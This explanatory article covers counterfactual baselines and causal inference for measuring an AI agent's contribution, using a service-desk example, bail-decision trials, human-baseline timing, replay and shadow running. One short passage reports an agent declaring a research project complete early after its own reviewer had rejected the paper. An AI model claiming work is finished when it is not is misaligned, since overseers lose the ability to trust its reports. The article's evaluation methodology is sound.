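# Counterfactual baselines for measuring what a deployed AI agent adds

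## What a counterfactual baseline is

A counterfactual baseline is an estimate of what would have happened if people had used a stated alternative instead of an AI agent. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or changing settings, without waiting for a person to approve each step. The results of a deployment alone don't show what the agent contributed, because some of the work would have been done anyway, and some might have been done better. Subtracting the baseline from the actual outcome gives an estimate of the agent's contribution. The methods for estimating the baseline come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of causes.

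Suppose a company has a service desk where employees file tickets when they cannot log in or their laptops will not join the network, and technicians work through the queue. The company then installs an AI agent to handle part of the queue. The agent reads a ticket, opens the relevant system and fixes the problem itself. It also has administrator rights, so it can change the systems that generate tickets. For example, it can rewrite a login script that keeps locking people out, or alter the monitoring rule that opens a ticket whenever a disk is nearly full. After three months, the managers want to know what the agent has added.

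### Two outcomes, one of them visible

A ticket scores 1 if the employee's problem is gone within two working days and 0 if not. Each ticket has two potential outcomes: Y(agent) is its score if the agent handles it, and Y(alternative) is its score under whatever the company would otherwise have done, such as giving it to a technician with the tools the desk already had. The effect of the agent on that ticket is Y(agent) − Y(alternative), which is 1 if only the agent would have fixed the problem in time, −1 if only the technician would have, and 0 if both or neither would have. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces this notation to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and the wider framework to Neyman and Donald Rubin.

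Four invented tickets show what the company can know:

| Ticket | Handled by | Y(agent) | Y(alternative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked account | agent | 1 | unknown |
| Broken printer driver | technician | unknown | 0 |
| No network access | agent | 0 | unknown |
| Missing software licence | technician | unknown | 1 |

Half of the table stays empty however carefully the company keeps its records. The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit (whatever receives the treatment, here a ticket), so nobody can observe the effect. He also stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, so the managers' question has no answer until they name the alternative.

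Holland still thought causal knowledge was possible. One way around the problem is to assume that things stay the same. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on is confident that it would have stayed dark otherwise, because lamps in that room don't usually come on by themselves and earlier flicks don't affect how the lamp responds now. Managers make the same assumption when they compare March, with technicians only, to April, with the agent, but it is much less plausible there. *A First Course in Causal Inference* explains why with the example of a person whose headache is gone after taking aspirin. The person before and the person after are two different units, each with one potential outcome missing, so comparing them doesn't reveal both outcomes for the same unit. The headache might have gone away without the aspirin, just as April's tickets might have been easier than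 March's.

The other way around the problem is to estimate the average effect over many tickets rather than the effect on each one. Tickets handled by the agent give an average for Y(agent), and tickets handled by the alternative give an average for Y(alternative). The difference between the two estimates the average effect, provided that the two sets of tickets are comparable.

### Uplift and the estimand

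Uplift is the change in an outcome caused by using the agent in place of a stated alternative. Suppose the agent resolves 75 of 100 tickets and technicians would have resolved 60 of the same 100. The uplift is 75 − 60 = 15 percentage points as a difference, or 75 / 60 = 1.25 as a ratio. An agent that resolved 54 would have an uplift of −6 points, or a ratio of 0.9.

The two forms can leave quite different impressions. A rise from 20 to 25 resolved tickets also gives a ratio of 1.25, but the difference is only 5 points. The ratio also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. If the analyst counts unresolved tickets, the original example becomes 25 against 40, a ratio of 0.625, while the difference is still 15 points with the sign reversed. A reader who has the baseline of 60 as well as the uplift can work out all of these figures.

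An average also doesn't show how the agent's results differ from the technicians' on individual tickets. An uplift of 15 points could come from an agent that fixes everything the technicians would have fixed and 15 more tickets, or from one that fixes all 40 tickets the technicians would have missed but fails on 25 they would have handled. In both cases, the agent fixes 75 tickets and the technicians would have fixed 60. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026), a paper on simulating potential outcomes, makes the general point that the probability of harm to an individual can't be determined without both potential outcomes. That may be tolerable for a service desk, but if the 25 newly failed tickets all come from the payroll department, the managers will want to know more than the average.

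Evaluators first need to settle the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What is Your Estimand?*, argue that researchers should state this target in terms that exist outside any statistical model. In practice, that means specifying whose outcomes count, which two alternatives are being compared, and over what period. "Tickets resolved" could cover every ticket or only those that the agent accepts, and it may or may not include a ticket that reopens a week later. The period matters because a rewritten login script, for example, takes time in the first week and saves time for months.

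*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a sentence template for such claims, written for trials in which people receive access to AI. Adapted to the desk, it would read: "For login and network tickets at this company, assignment to the agent raised the share resolved within two working days by an estimated 15 percentage points, compared with technicians using their existing tools, over three months." A full version would also include a confidence interval and the limits on where the finding applies. According to the guidelines, a claim that doesn't fit the template probably goes further than the evidence supports.

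### What a fair comparison assumes

The tickets that the agent handles have to be comparable with the tickets that supply the baseline. Suppose that a dispatcher sends the agent the simple ones. The agent resolves 75 per 100 of its pile and the technicians resolve 50 per 100 of theirs, so the visible gap is 25 points. But the technicians would have resolved 70 per 100 of the agent's pile. The gap then splits as follows:

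75 − 50 = (75 − 70) + (70 − 50) = 5 + 20

The agent caused only 5 of the points, and the other 20 come from its pile being easier. Holland derives this split assuming the effect is the same for every unit. When the effect varies, the same arithmetic holds for the average effect on the pile the agent received.

The distortion can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* simulates 500 patients for whom a treatment is harmful on average, with a true effect of about −0.5. When a perfect doctor treats only the patients whom the treatment will not harm, the average outcome is 2.17 higher among the treated than the untreated. When a doctor decides by coin toss, the difference is −0.55, close to the true effect. Random assignment works because the coin toss is unrelated to how a patient, or a ticket, would have fared either way.

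A fair comparison also needs a stable, well-defined treatment. "The agent" must refer to one thing, or any differences between its versions must not affect the outcome. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with surgery, where a patient's genes are a background characteristic but the surgeon's skill is a version of the treatment, possibly a hidden one. On the service desk, a ticket's difficulty is a background characteristic, while the agent's model, permissions and instructions make up the version of the treatment. The human alternative also has versions, such as a technician with ten years' experience or a new hire at the end of a double shift.

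Finally, the treatment of one unit must not affect the outcome of another. Statisticians call this the assumption of no interference, and Rubin combined it with the requirement of a well-defined treatment as the "stable unit treatment value assumption" (SUTVA). Vaccination violates the no-interference assumption, since a person's risk of flu falls when their friends get the vaccine. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), a review written for economists, calls the assumption implausible in many cases, and an agent with administrator rights makes it even less plausible.

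Such an agent is most likely to violate this last assumption. Suppose that 1,000 tickets arrive each month and that the technicians resolve 600 of them. A faulty login script produces 300 of the tickets, all easy, and the technicians resolve every one. They resolve 300 of the other 700. Now the agent takes half the queue and, in its first week, rewrites the script. From then on, 700 tickets arrive each month. If the agent and the technicians are equally good at resolving these, each resolves about 43 per 100. Comparing them shows an uplift of zero, and comparing with the previous month shows a fall of 17 points, even though 300 lockouts a month have stopped. The technicians' tickets no longer represent a world without the agent, because the agent repaired the script for everybody, and the tickets that never arrived have no score. An analyst could instead compare larger units, such as whole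 offices over a month, and measure an outcome such as working hours lost. Experimental designs for interference build on that idea.

An agent weakens some of the other assumptions more than others. Random routing still makes the two groups of tickets comparable at the moment of assignment. But the treatment, having the agent handle a ticket, changes from month to month, partly because vendors update models and partly because the agent in its third month works on systems that it altered in the first two.

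An assistant that only advises causes fewer of these difficulties, because a person takes the last step. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) observes that a predictive model's effect depends on how people behave, including the rules of thumb that users form about where the model is reliable. It sets limits on a new model's effect by assuming that a correct prediction leads to outcomes no worse than those under models that predicted wrongly. This reasoning suits a system that makes a recommendation on a given case, but it applies poorly to the service-desk agent, whose first action can change which cases come next. The difference is partly one of degree, since a technician who takes an assistant's advice can also rewrite a login script, but the technician decides whether to do it and works at human speed.

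### Control conditions, baselines and the word "uplift"

The word "baseline" has several uses in this literature. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed practitioners who run studies of how AI access changes human performance. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, the resulting paper, uses "control condition" for the comparison group within one study, from which researchers estimate the causal effect, and "baseline" for a reference point used to judge the size of an uplift across studies or over time.

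Suppose the company randomly assigns half of its tickets to an agent, which resolves 75 per 100, and half to technicians with a chatbot, who resolve 68. The technicians are the control condition. Their average can serve as a counterfactual baseline because it estimates how many of the agent's tickets they would have resolved, as long as the agent has not affected their half. The managers, however, use as their baseline the 60 per 100 that the desk resolved two years earlier, before it had the chatbot. The agent is 15 points above that figure and 7 above the control condition, but randomisation supports only the 7, because the 15 includes the effects of whatever else changed in those two years. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that writers loosely call both a control group and a measurement taken before the agent arrived a "baseline", but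 the earlier measurement cannot replace the control group.

Paskov and colleagues accept "uplift" as the emerging consensus term but call it a misnomer, since access to AI does not always improve performance. The 2026 guidelines object more strongly, arguing that the word presupposes improvement and so biases how researchers design, analyse and report their studies. They prefer "treatment effect", which does not imply a direction. "Uplift" does suggest improvement, but the claim that it distorts studies would need its own evidence. Defining uplift as a signed quantity, so that −6 points is an ordinary result, removes most of the problem. The term would still be ambiguous about what the AI is compared with. The guidelines point out that OpenAI has used "uplift" for changes between versions of a model, whereas most researchers use it for a change in what people can do.

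### Two ways to specify the baseline

A recorded-trace baseline (a descriptive label, not a standard term) comes from a log of what a human or an earlier system did. The desk's archive might contain a network ticket from last spring, with each command the technician typed, its time and its result. An analyst gives the same ticket to the agent and uses the technician's result as Y(alternative). This is attractive because a person did the work under real conditions and the company already has the data. But the log contains one fixed sequence of actions, and replaying it goes wrong once the agent has changed the situation the technician was responding to.

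A condition-defined baseline (also a descriptive label) specifies who or what does the work and with which tools, information and time, but not which actions they take. For the desk, it might specify a technician with two years' experience, the existing administrator console, no AI assistance and 30 minutes per ticket. That technician can respond to whatever arises, including a login script that fails in a new way. The company must then find out what such a technician would do, either by having people do the work again or by modelling them, which only estimates an outcome that nobody saw. The specification must also be detailed enough to exclude hidden versions of the alternative. If it omits whether the technician may phone a colleague in the network team, two analysts can both follow it correctly and get different values of Y(alternative).

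## Choosing what the agent is compared with

The comparator should follow from the decision managers face. Paskov and colleagues count a control condition that fails to represent the relevant counterfactual as a threat to construct validity, the match between what a study measures and what its readers take it to measure. A trial with such a control can correctly estimate the agent's effect relative to that control and still be no use to the managers.

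### Six comparators on one service desk

Suppose the company could run the same 100 tickets under every arrangement available to it. In this new set of invented figures, the agent working alone resolves 75.

| Comparator | Resolved per 100 | Uplift of the agent alone | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 20 | 55 | Deploy the agent on work nobody does now |
| Old chatbot | 50 | 25 | Upgrade from the earlier system |
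| Staff alone | 60 | 15 | Deploy where staff have no tools |
| Staff with existing tools | 72 | 3 | Replace the current desk |
| Staff with the agent | 78 | −3 | Assist staff or replace them |
| Best available alternative | 78 | −3 | Choose among all the options |

The agent should be compared with no action when the work would otherwise go undone, as with low-priority requests that no technician ever reaches. The agent can add a lot there even if it is worse than a technician. On tickets that technicians do handle, the same comparison credits the agent with work they would have done anyway.

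A comparison with staff alone has a similar flaw. If the technicians have had remote-access software and an archive of past fixes for years, the figure of 60 leaves out tools they already use, and that omission accounts for 12 of the agent's 15-point lead. The chatbot's 50 matters only if the chatbot would otherwise keep handling these tickets.

The gains from replacing staff and from assisting them need to be calculated separately. Replacing the technicians with the agent takes the desk from 72 to 75, a gain of 3 points. Giving them the agent takes it from 72 to 78, a gain of 6. Managers who looked only at the 3-point gain would conclude that replacement works and miss that it resolves fewer tickets than assistance. The best available alternative to replacement also depends on how hard managers have looked for one. If nobody thinks of assisting the technicians, that alternative drops from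 78 to 72 and the agent's uplift rises from −3 to 3, although the agent hasn't changed.

### A trial with judges and a risk score

To choose between replacing people and assisting them, an evaluator needs to compare the results of humans alone, humans with AI, and AI alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) develops a framework for this comparison and applies it to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At an arrestee's first court appearance, the judge either releases the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or imposes cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score calculated from age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns it into a recommendation for one of these options. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the PSA. Their interim data cover 1,891 first-arrest cases.

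The judge can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond. The framework combines them into one measure of risk:

R = (proportion of false negatives) + ℓ × (proportion of false positives)

Here ℓ is the loss from a false positive relative to a false negative. With ℓ = 1, R is the share of all decisions that are wrong.

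Nobody can see the false positives. A person who cannot pay bail stays in jail, so nobody learns how they would have behaved outside. A person who pays goes free, but under different conditions from a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes.

Randomisation solves part of it. Apart from chance differences, the two groups of cases contain the same share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. The judge either releases these people, which the data show, or imposes unnecessary bail, which the data don't show. If the judge correctly releases more of them after seeing the PSA, unnecessary bail must have fallen by the same amount. Imai (2025), in slides that share the paper's title, gives the counts for new crimes:

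| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

False negatives fell by 1.1 points. Correct releases rose by 0.7 points, so false positives fell by an estimated 0.7. The raw error rate is therefore about 1.7 points lower with the PSA, even though neither group's own error rate can be calculated. A change that small could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjust for the arrestees' characteristics, find no statistically significant improvement in the judge's decisions. The judge did follow the PSA's recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it.

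The AI-alone comparison is harder because the PSA never made a decision by itself. But its recommendation is available for every case, so the researchers can see where it disagrees with the judge. In the 943 cases the judge decided without seeing the PSA, the two agree 659 times, and in those cases they are either both right or both wrong. In another 195, the judge released someone for whom the PSA recommended bail, and the person's later behaviour shows which was right.

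That leaves 89 cases in which the judge imposed bail and the PSA recommended release. In these cases, the PSA makes 89 more errors than the judge if all 89 people would have committed new crimes, and 89 fewer if none would have. The difference in total errors therefore lies in a range 178 cases wide, or about 19% of the 943 cases. The framework narrows this range by combining both groups, since the data from each limit the estimates of how the same kinds of people behave. The range is also narrower when the judge and the algorithm agree more often.

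Even with bounds instead of exact figures, the researchers find that the PSA alone would impose substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge. Differences in false negatives are mostly not statistically significant. For new crimes, the judge alone is preferable when ℓ is at least 1.78. Below that, the data don't show which is better, and the PSA alone isn't preferable at any value from 0.01 to 100. An earlier version, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), also gives thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent crimes. So a reader who considers both errors equally bad (ℓ = 1) can conclude that the judge alone is preferable for violent crime, but can't conclude either way for crime in general. The paper's statement that PSA-alone decisions are "less accurate" is best supported for false positives.

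Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it too would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. This result is weak evidence about current models. It also doesn't compare judgement alone, because a judge may have information the model lacked, such as a police affidavit and a defence lawyer's account of the arrestee's job and family.

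The framework has limits that matter for agents. It judges each decision only by what the person would have done on a signature bond, leaving out the effects of bail itself, and it assumes no interference between cases. Its bounds on AI-alone decisions also require that the algorithm's decision can be calculated from the case file. This works for a risk score, but each action a service-desk agent takes depends on how the system responded to the last, so the company has to run the agent to find out what it would have done with a technician's ticket.

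### Checking a joint workflow against both alternatives

Many organisations already have people and agents working together, so they don't observe how either would do alone. Khosravi and Huo (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* that such a workflow is worth keeping only if it beats both the human alone and the agent alone. On the invented desk it does, with 78 against 72 for the human and 75 for the agent.

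Clinicians working with AI can do better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed 8,723 judgements by clinicians reading chest X-rays or diagnosing melanoma, across six study settings, and found this pattern in the average scores for all six. In one melanoma setting, on a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast, assisted clinicians scored 0.084 higher than unassisted ones and 0.021 lower than the AI alone. A hospital that compared only clinicians with and without AI would have seen the improvement but missed that the AI scored higher by itself. These were reader studies rather than deployments, and some clinicians saw the same case more than once. On a coding benchmark designed for collaboration, by contrast, the agent alone passed 0.67% of tasks, humans alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%.

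To estimate the missing outcomes, Khosravi and Huo propose replaying a random sample of tasks with the human alone or the agent alone. Replays are expensive, so their method gives each task its own probability of a replay, which is higher where the result is hard to predict and where that comparison needs more evidence. The estimated gain on one task is:

gain = T − m − (R / q) × (Y − m)

The estimate of the agent's gain is T − m − (R/q)(Y − m), where T is the result of the joint workflow, m is the predicted result of the alternative, q is the probability of a replay, R is 1 if the replay happens and 0 if not, and Y is the replay's result. For a ticket that the joint workflow resolved and a technician alone would not have, T = 1 and Y = 0. If m = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the estimate is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 without a replay and 1 − 0.6 − 5 × (0 − 0.6) = 3.4 with one. The average is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 3.4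 = 1, which is the true gain. Poor predictions therefore make the estimate noisier without biasing it. On a service desk, somebody has to restore the fault before a replay, because a technician can't unlock an account that the agent has already unlocked.

### Giving both sides the same conditions

A fair comparison also depends on how the comparator is tested. If the company tests its technicians on an unfamiliar system, with ten minutes a ticket and no preparation, they will resolve fewer than 72 tickets, and the agent's measured uplift will grow even though the agent has not changed.

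*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at designing machine-learning experiments, and took more care than most studies over the comparison. The experts were 24 people with research experience related to their tasks. Both models and experts described an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent carried it out without being told whether a person or a model had written the instructions. Each side had 40 hours of computing on one chip and 120 hours of clock time. The experts were also paid for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before they started.

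The number of attempts is easier to overlook. Jaffe and Sherburn use the best of at least two expert attempts on each task as their baseline, but average a model's results over six runs, which favours the humans. If two unaided technicians try every ticket independently, each with a 60% chance of success, and the company counts a ticket as resolved when either succeeds, the baseline rises from 60 to 100 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 84. The agent's uplift then falls from 15 points to −9. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build and improve other agents, compares each of two human attempts with the mean of three successful agent builds. The agent trails the stronger human on most tasks, but neither side is consistently ahead when both human attempts are counted.

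The two studies also differ in the tools they allowed. Participants in *AppSci-Bench* could use an AI coding assistant, so the comparison is with a human who has existing tools. Jaffe and Sherburn barred their experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, since that was the skill they wanted to measure. Either rule can be right, but an evaluator who wants to know what an agent adds to a working team shouldn't take away the tools the team already has. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) warns against switching off caching or automated tests in the older workflow to give the new one an artificial advantage.

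The agent and whatever it is compared with also have to have the same information. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models on four of their tasks. They measure performance by a compute multiplier, which is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four tasks the fall was not statistically significant. The experts always had the scoring method and might also have done worse without it, so 0.54 is best read as a lower bound on what the multiplier would be if neither side had it.

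Equal limits don't guarantee equal effort. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long runs in which the agents could check their remaining time and money at any moment. Both runs used less than half of their budget for model use. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. An evaluator can keep prompting an agent to continue, but then the system being tested includes a person's attention.

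Any staff attention the agent needs costs money, including time spent checking its work. If a technician spends six minutes reviewing each ticket the agent handles, 100 tickets take 10 hours of review. Technicians who need 30 minutes a ticket would have spent 50 hours on the same work, so the agent saves 40 hours rather than 50. The review should also hold the agent and the technicians to the same standard, so that a ticket that reopens after a week counts the same way whoever closed it.

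Readers can judge these choices only if evaluators publish them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks from AI, asks evaluators to report the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications and recruitment, the testing conditions, and any important differences from the AI's test. It also asks evaluators with no human baseline to explain why one was inappropriate or infeasible.

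### Timing the human baseline

When the outcome is speed, the baseline is the time a person takes, which depends on how the evaluator counts that time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In a January 2026 METR note, one of the measure's main authors wrote that different conventions for human baseline times could change the horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

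One convention is the choice of average. If two technicians fix the same fault, one in one hour and the other in four, the arithmetic mean is 2.5 hours, while the geometric mean, the square root of 1 × 4, is 2 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's measure, uses the geometric mean because a few very long times would otherwise dominate, and because it predicts model performance better. According to the METR note, arithmetic means would raise the averages by about 25%. This choice could determine whether the company finds that the agent saves time. An agent that needs 2 hours and 15 minutes, including review, is slower than the geometric mean but faster than the arithmetic mean.

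If a third technician gives up after three hours, the evaluator can discard the failed attempt or treat it as evidence that the job takes more than three hours, which lengthens the baseline. METR discarded failures, arguing that people often failed for reasons irrelevant to models, such as boredom or a lack of expertise. Its pay scheme also contributed to failures by giving contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks with higher expected earnings. But the people who finish a hard task are probably faster than those who don't, so discarding failures makes the baseline too short and the agent's time saving look too small.

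Skill matters too, as top engineers would be faster than the skilled professionals METR hired. These differences have little effect on a trend across models if the conventions stay the same. METR's figures also have a larger source of uncertainty, as the note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But a company comparing one agent with its own staff has no trend to rely on, so it needs the absolute figure to be accurate.

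### Equal resources or resources as deployed

A fair objection is that much of this matching is artificial. Agents are cheaper and faster than people, and no company would pay for 120 hours of an agent's time just because an expert needed them. In Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison, the two sides had equal computing and clock time, but their costs differed widely. A run by the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, which had a compute multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), cost $282 on average. An expert's run cost $9,123, including salary.

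An equal-resource comparison holds computing time and the coding agent fixed to show who designs better experiments, which is what a forecaster of AI research needs to know. A research manager deciding what to buy should use an as-deployed comparison, which lets each side work as it normally would and counts the full cost. Using one comparison to answer the other's question can lead to mistakes, such as presenting a gain that came from extra spending as a gain in skill.

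The objection is still partly right, because no comparison can equalise everything. When computing and clock time were equal, costs differed by a factor of about 32. Equal spending would give the model far more computing or many more attempts. *Between Spark and Silicon* makes a similar point about clock time, and lists workers, software licences, computing, tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and human attention as resources to account for. A claim of "equal resources" is therefore incomplete unless the evaluator specifies which resources were equal.

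It is also unclear how the cheaper side of the comparison would perform with a bigger budget. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that models could perform significantly better if their spending matched the experts'. When they made Claude Opus 5.0 do much more reasoning between experiments, total cost rose by 53% and it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient. The confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra reasoning may not have helped.

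Costs can also change which option is better for the service desk. Suppose a technician's time costs $20 a ticket, the agent $1 and reviewing its work $5. The agent with review resolves 75 tickets for $600, while technicians using the agent resolve 78 for $2,100. The three extra tickets cost $500 each, and whether that is worth paying depends on what an unresolved ticket costs the company.

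## Using recorded traces as the baseline

To build a recorded-trace baseline, analysts can compare logs from before and after the agent was deployed, run the agent on old tickets and compare its results with the recorded ones, or have it propose actions on live tickets while technicians do the work.

### Comparing logs from before and after

For a before-and-after comparison, the analyst picks an outcome, such as handling time, adds it up over a period without the agent and an equal period with it, and subtracts. The desk must have recorded the outcome in the same way throughout, and the work that would have arrived without the agent must have stayed the same. The choice of outcome also matters when an agent can prevent tickets, as in this invented month:

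| | Before the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tickets | 80 at 10 minutes | 20 at 8 minutes |
| Hard tickets | 20 at 60 minutes | 20 at 50 minutes |
| Total time | 2,000 minutes | 1,160 minutes |
| Mean time per ticket | 20 minutes | 29 minutes |

The agent has repaired the login script, which prevents 60 easy tickets, and it handles both kinds of ticket faster than the technicians did. Total time falls by 42%, but the mean time per ticket rises by 45% because most of the easy tickets, which lowered the mean, no longer arrive. A manager who looks only at the mean would conclude that the agent has slowed the desk down.

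Comparing easy and hard tickets separately correctly shows an improvement but misses most of the time saved. Faster handling saved 40 of the 840 minutes on easy tickets (20 × 2) and 200 on hard ones (20 × 10). Preventing 60 tickets that would have taken 10 minutes each saved the other 600. The mean can also fall when total time rises. If an agent left handling times for the original 100 tickets unchanged but opened 100 trivial ones that took 5 minutes each, total time would rise from 2,000 to 2,500 minutes while the mean fell from 20 to 12.5.

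The total still depends on the assumption that 100 tickets would have arrived without the agent. If a vendor's update would have removed 30 easy tickets that month, the baseline is 1,700 minutes and the agent saved 540 minutes rather than 840. Data from earlier months or from offices without the agent can show whether ticket numbers were already falling, but switching the agent on and off at random gives stronger evidence.

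### Replaying a logged case

To replay a ticket, the analyst gives the agent everything the technician could see before acting, hides what the technician did, and records what the agent does. This works well when the evaluation covers a single step and the agent's choice on one case can't affect the next.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, used replay to evaluate systems that choose which news story to show on Yahoo's front page. Each log entry held the visitor's details, the story on display and whether the visitor clicked. The evaluator goes through the entries in order and keeps only those where the new system picks the story that the visitor saw, because nobody knows whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. The original system had picked stories at random, so the remaining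 entries are a fair sample of all visits. The estimates agreed well with live tests. However, with 20 stories to choose from, only about one entry in 20 can be used.

Suppose an agent's job is to send each service desk ticket to the right team, and the analyst keeps only the tickets on which the agent agrees with the dispatcher. Because the dispatcher doesn't choose at random, those tickets will mostly be the obvious ones, and the agent's score will be too high.

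Repairing a fault takes several steps, and replay stops being valid at the agent's first action that differs from the log. Suppose the technician checked the network adapter, saw that it was off, switched it on and closed the ticket. The agent starts by asking the laptop for its network address instead, and the log doesn't contain a reply to that command. If the analyst feeds the agent the next recorded line anyway, the agent gets a response to the technician's action. The recorded laptop also comes back online at the same point whatever the agent does, even if the agent has just deleted the adapter's settings.

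An agent that matches the technician 90% of the time at each step has only a 35% chance of matching ten steps in a row. On tickets where the agent matches every step, its result is the same as the technician's, so the measured uplift is zero. Replay can't finish the tickets on which the agent could have done better or worse. One way to see how those end is to restore a saved copy of the system and let the agent continue live.

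### Shadow running

In shadow running, the agent receives live tickets at the same time as the technicians and proposes actions that nobody carries out. It needs permission to read the desk's systems but not to change them, so the company can test it on current tickets and it can't break anything. The technicians must not see its proposals, or their work will no longer show how the desk performs without the agent.

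If the agent only labels tickets as urgent or routine, the comparison is sound, because a label that nobody uses can't affect later tickets. In longer repairs, each new proposal starts from wherever the technician left the system, so neither the agent's mistakes nor its successes build up. An agent whose second command would have locked it out of a server still has access for its third, because the technician ran a sensible command instead. Similarly, an agent that would already have fixed the fault has to keep making proposals about it.

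When the agent and the technician disagree, the company sees only the result of the technician's action. Scoring the agent by agreement assumes the technician is always right, so the agent can never score higher than the technician. Asking experts to judge the proposals avoids that problem, but it measures their opinion of an action rather than the effect the action would have had.

### Recorded roads and recorded markets

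Developers of self-driving software have studied this problem closely. In an open-loop test, the software receives recorded scenes from a human's drive, and the evaluator scores the path it plans. In a closed-loop test, the software drives, so each scene depends on its earlier actions. For safety, developers run closed-loop tests only in simulation, as *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), gives several reasons why the two kinds of test produce different results. An open-loop test scores the software in situations that an expert driver reached, not those it would have reached itself. It also often marks down good alternatives to the expert's path and typically leaves out other road users' reactions.

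Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for systems tested both open-loop and closed-loop. For seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the human's path didn't predict the closed-loop driving score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.43), although the seven pairs of figures in the paper give about −0.14. The system with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score, 37.72 out of 100, while the best score was 65.89.

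A different open-loop score, which combines collisions, staying on the road, comfort and progress, did much better. Its rank correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.90 across eight systems. A cautious system called SafeDrive still came third on the recordings but fifth in simulation, where it could lose points for driving too slowly. Wang and colleagues suggest that small deviations compound. A car that drives slightly slowly for four seconds loses about 2% of its progress score, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually run out of time. They offer this as a possible explanation, which can't be confirmed with only eight systems and simulator scores that vary by about 5 points between runs. The results suggest that recordings can be used to rank systems fairly well if the score reflects what would matter later, but how closely a system copies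 the human driver is a poor guide to how well it will drive.

Some tests combine simulation with recorded behavior. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the car moves freely and the simulator generates what it sees from its new position, while other road users keep to their recorded paths. A service desk could similarly let the agent work on a restored laptop while taking the employee's replies from the log. The agent would see the effects of its own commands, but the employee's replies would not change in response to its questions.

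Traders test strategies with market replay, in which other traders' recorded orders arrive at their original times. In a real market, other traders would react to a large purchase, because it uses up the cheapest offers and pushes the price up. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, placed large orders in a replay and in an interactive simulation with 100 simple artificial traders. In the replay, the price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path because the recorded orders didn't respond to the change, whereas in the simulation it settled at a new level. The researchers ran each simulation twice from the same random seed, with and without the large order, so they could see both outcomes, which nobody can do in a real market.

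Balch and colleagues aren't certain that simulation is better. A lasting change in price fits existing market models more closely, but the artificial traders may not behave like real ones. Newer work has the same difficulty. Frey (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, inserted orders into AI models that generate streams of market activity and found that the models respond. Under the traditional square-root law, an order with four times the share of trading moves the price twice as much. In the models Frey tested, it would move the price 2.4 to 5.4 times as much, and the effect didn't fade after the order was complete.

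How much this matters depends on the agent's size relative to its environment. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) treats the assumption that the market doesn't respond to the algorithm as mild when the algorithm accounts for 4.5% of trading and strained at 6.9%. Those figures come from one futures contract and don't apply to a service desk, but the reasoning does. Replaying a few tickets from a busy month does little harm, whereas an agent that takes half the queue changes what everyone else works on.

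### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy to estimate how another would perform. A policy is the rule a person or machine uses to choose an action in each situation. The analyst uses many tickets, rather than following a single one past the point of divergence, and gives more weight to those on which the technician did what the agent would probably have done.

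The importance-weighted estimate for a single step is:

V = (1/n) × Σ ρ × r, where ρ = π_agent(a | s) / π_tech(a | s)

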